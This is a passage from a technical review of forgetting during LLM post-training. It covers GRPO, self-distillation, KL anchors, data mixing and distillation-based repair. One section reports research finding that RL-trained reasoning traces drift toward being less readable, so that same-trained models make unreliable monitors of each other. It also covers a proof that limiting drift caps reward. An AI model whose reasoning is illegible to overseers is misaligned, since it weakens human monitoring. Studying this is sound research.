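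GRPO's good retention did not come from an anchor either, because its KL coefficient was zero. It used a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate for self-distillation, and batches of 64 responses instead of 256. Smaller steps and less data should both reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* compared methods at equal performance on the new task. The team did not do this either, so the results cannot separate the effect of the method from that of gentler training.

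The result carried over to other models, with some variation. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model started at 50.0 per cent on AIME and, after three stages, scored 20.6 with the frozen teacher, 58.3 with GRPO and zero with supervised fine-tuning. The average score of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, fell much less with the frozen teacher, from 46.0 to 45.6 per cent after four stages, while GRPO raised the same average to 59.9.

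### Conflicting findings on self-distillation

In their review of August 2026, Robert and Qader compare these results with two that seem to contradict them. In the paper that introduced SDFT, self-distillation reduced forgetting. In the paper that introduced SDPO, the method used in the four-task experiment, SDPO harmed earlier abilities less than GRPO did.

The SDFT result is fairly easy to reconcile, since SDFT was compared with supervised fine-tuning. Robert and Qader propose that supervised fine-tuning causes the most forgetting, self-distillation less, and reinforcement learning with a single reward per response the least. The SDPO result reverses the order of the last two. Robert and Qader call that discrepancy unresolved, and point out that one study trained on a single task and the other on a sequence of tasks.

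That difference cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that, after the mathematics stage alone, scores on the other subjects had already risen by 1.7 points on average with GRPO and fallen by 0.9 with self-distillation. The learning rates are a more likely explanation. A fair test would train with both methods at several learning rates and compare the runs that reach the same score on the new task.

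The worked example with methods A and B shows how a self-teacher can increase forgetting even though the model learns from its own responses. If the teacher is given a solution that uses method B, it pushes the policy towards using only B. Such a policy is 1.39 nats further from the initial model than one that stops making errors. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's target is at least as far from the initial model as the closest policy with the same success rate. The extra distance is zero only if the teacher keeps the correct responses in their original proportions.

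### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use this text to check what a model is doing. Rewards for correct answers do not require the text to make sense to anyone else. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies what happens to this text during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR).

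They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with five random seeds for each method. To test readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90 per cent of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the final answer from each fragment without seeing the problem. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

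For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from supervised fine-tuning, even between snapshots with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller attribute this contrast between the models to how much each had to learn. Qwen started with a correct answer in about 61 per cent of its responses but often went on to invent further problems, so most of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8 and 3 per cent and had to find new ways of solving the problems.

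This account is plausible, but it rests on three models, only one of which could already do the task. The comparison also gives little evidence about drift from the starting point. The supervised runs trained models to imitate human-written solutions, so the gap could exist because reinforcement learning made the reasoning less readable or because supervised fine-tuning made it more readable. The experiments did not test whether an anchor would have helped.

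In a second test, copies of Llama and Gemma trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds were worse at following each other's reasoning than copies trained on demonstrations were. Each run seems to have produced different habits, so a model may not be a reliable monitor for another model trained the same way.

### Does limiting language drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They define drift as KL(human ‖ model), where "human" is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The proof makes these assumptions:

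- The reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.
- The vocabulary and the lengths of prompts, reasoning and answers are finite.
- People and models give every possible response some probability, however small.
- The training data also give every possible answer some probability, and for each prompt some answers are more likely than others.

The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, so KL(human ‖ policy) is infinite for that policy. Mixing a little of it into the best policy within some finite KL limit produces a policy that earns more reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

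The proof does not show that the reasoning has to become unreadable. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same style but is correct 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is 0.14 nats, all of it from making fewer mistakes. At 99.9 per cent accuracy the drift is 0.37 nats, and at 99.9999 per cent it is 1.06. The drift grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, but at such high accuracy a tighter limit on drift would reduce accuracy by almost nothing.

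Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers and that the size of the trade-off depends on the task. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave correct answers would have to be using words in a new sense. But a model could instead write the rare correct human solutions more often, and those would remain readable.

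The result also depends on the direction of the KL. A policy that wrote only the human responses with correct answers would earn the full reward. Its KL(policy ‖ human) would be 0.11 nats if people are right 90 per cent of the time and 4.6 nats if they are right 1 per cent of the time. A loose enough cap on the KL in this direction, which most KL penalties use, therefore need not reduce the reward.

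The researchers did not test this theorem experimentally, but they cite one real case that fits it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for this made the text more readable but reduced performance. This result covers only one kind of restraint on one model, so it does not show that every restraint must reduce performance.

### Preserving old behaviour through data

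An anchor preserves behaviour only on the prompts where the training code computes the penalty. Training on older data as well extends the protection. The developers of InstructGPT maximised

E[r] − β · KL(policy ‖ anchor) + γ · E[ log π(text) ],

where the last average is over passages from the pretraining data and γ sets its weight. The new term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising KL(data ‖ policy), so it penalises the model heavily for giving up something that the data contain, which the usual penalty hardly does.

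The InstructGPT team compared mixing in pretraining text with raising β, the KL penalty's weight. On two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP, mixing in pretraining text reversed the drop in scores with little effect on the reward. A larger β reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores. Using the pretrained GPT-3 as the anchor instead of the demonstration-tuned model made little difference. In the translation experiment that Noukhovitch and colleagues used to test Elastic Reset, extra training on the original data also preserved much more of the English than a KL penalty did.

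Mixing in old data makes KL on the new task a less reliable warning sign of forgetting. The old data can protect unrelated abilities without bringing the policy closer to the initial model on the new task. When it does, a curve relating KL to forgetting that was fitted to runs without old data would predict too much forgetting.

Robert and Qader describe a more selective method called DPH-RL. Before training, it separates the problems that the initial model can already solve from the rest. On the solved problems, a penalty for diverging from the initial model discourages the policy from losing any of its old solutions. The other problems carry no penalty, so the model can explore freely. The initial model's responses can be stored in advance, so the initial model doesn't have to run during training.

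### Restoring behaviour afterwards

Distillation from an earlier version of a model can restore behaviour that the model has lost. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes how the AI company Thinking Machines did this with an assistant that had to learn a set of internal documents. The procedure is the same as in self-distillation, except that the teacher gets no extra information. This leaves only the usual KL penalty, with the earlier model as the anchor and no reward.

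The starting point was Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well. Yiran's notes on the post give these scores:

| Version | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IF-eval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, with chat data for the rest | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then taught by the original model | 41% | 83% |

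Mixing in chat data reduced the loss on IF-eval from 40 points to six, and distillation recovered four of those six. IF-eval has about 540 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points and the size of the recovery is uncertain. Knowledge of the documents also improved, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better makes better use of the information it was trained on.

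The choice of prompts for such a repair strongly affects how much new knowledge the model keeps. The original model doesn't know the documents, so it would assign low probabilities to correct answers about them, and training the new model to match it on those questions would erase the new knowledge. General chat prompts restore the old manner of answering with less risk to the new facts. A fixed anchor applied to every prompt throughout the run doesn't separate these two kinds of prompt.

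Large developers now use this method routinely, as in GLM-5's final training stage. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned in a similar way from more than ten specialised teachers. But combining goals in one stage can be difficult. Robert and Qader cite work in which the updates that restored general abilities often opposed those that preserved the new skill, so the researchers had to alternate between the two kinds of update.

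Moving the weights part of the way back, as WARP does, takes less compute because it needs no further training. Wang and colleagues tried this after the mathematics stage with the frozen teacher. Moving halfway back to the old weights raised the GPQA score from 58.7 to 62.3 per cent, close to the original 62.9, and the logic puzzle score from 74.5 to 76.4. The AIME score fell from 56.4 to 51.7 per cent but kept most of the gain from training.

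Both repairs require a copy of the model from before it lost the behaviour. A recent checkpoint may already lack the behaviour, so a developer who resets the anchor during a run and overwrites the initial weights loses the best teacher model for restoring it.
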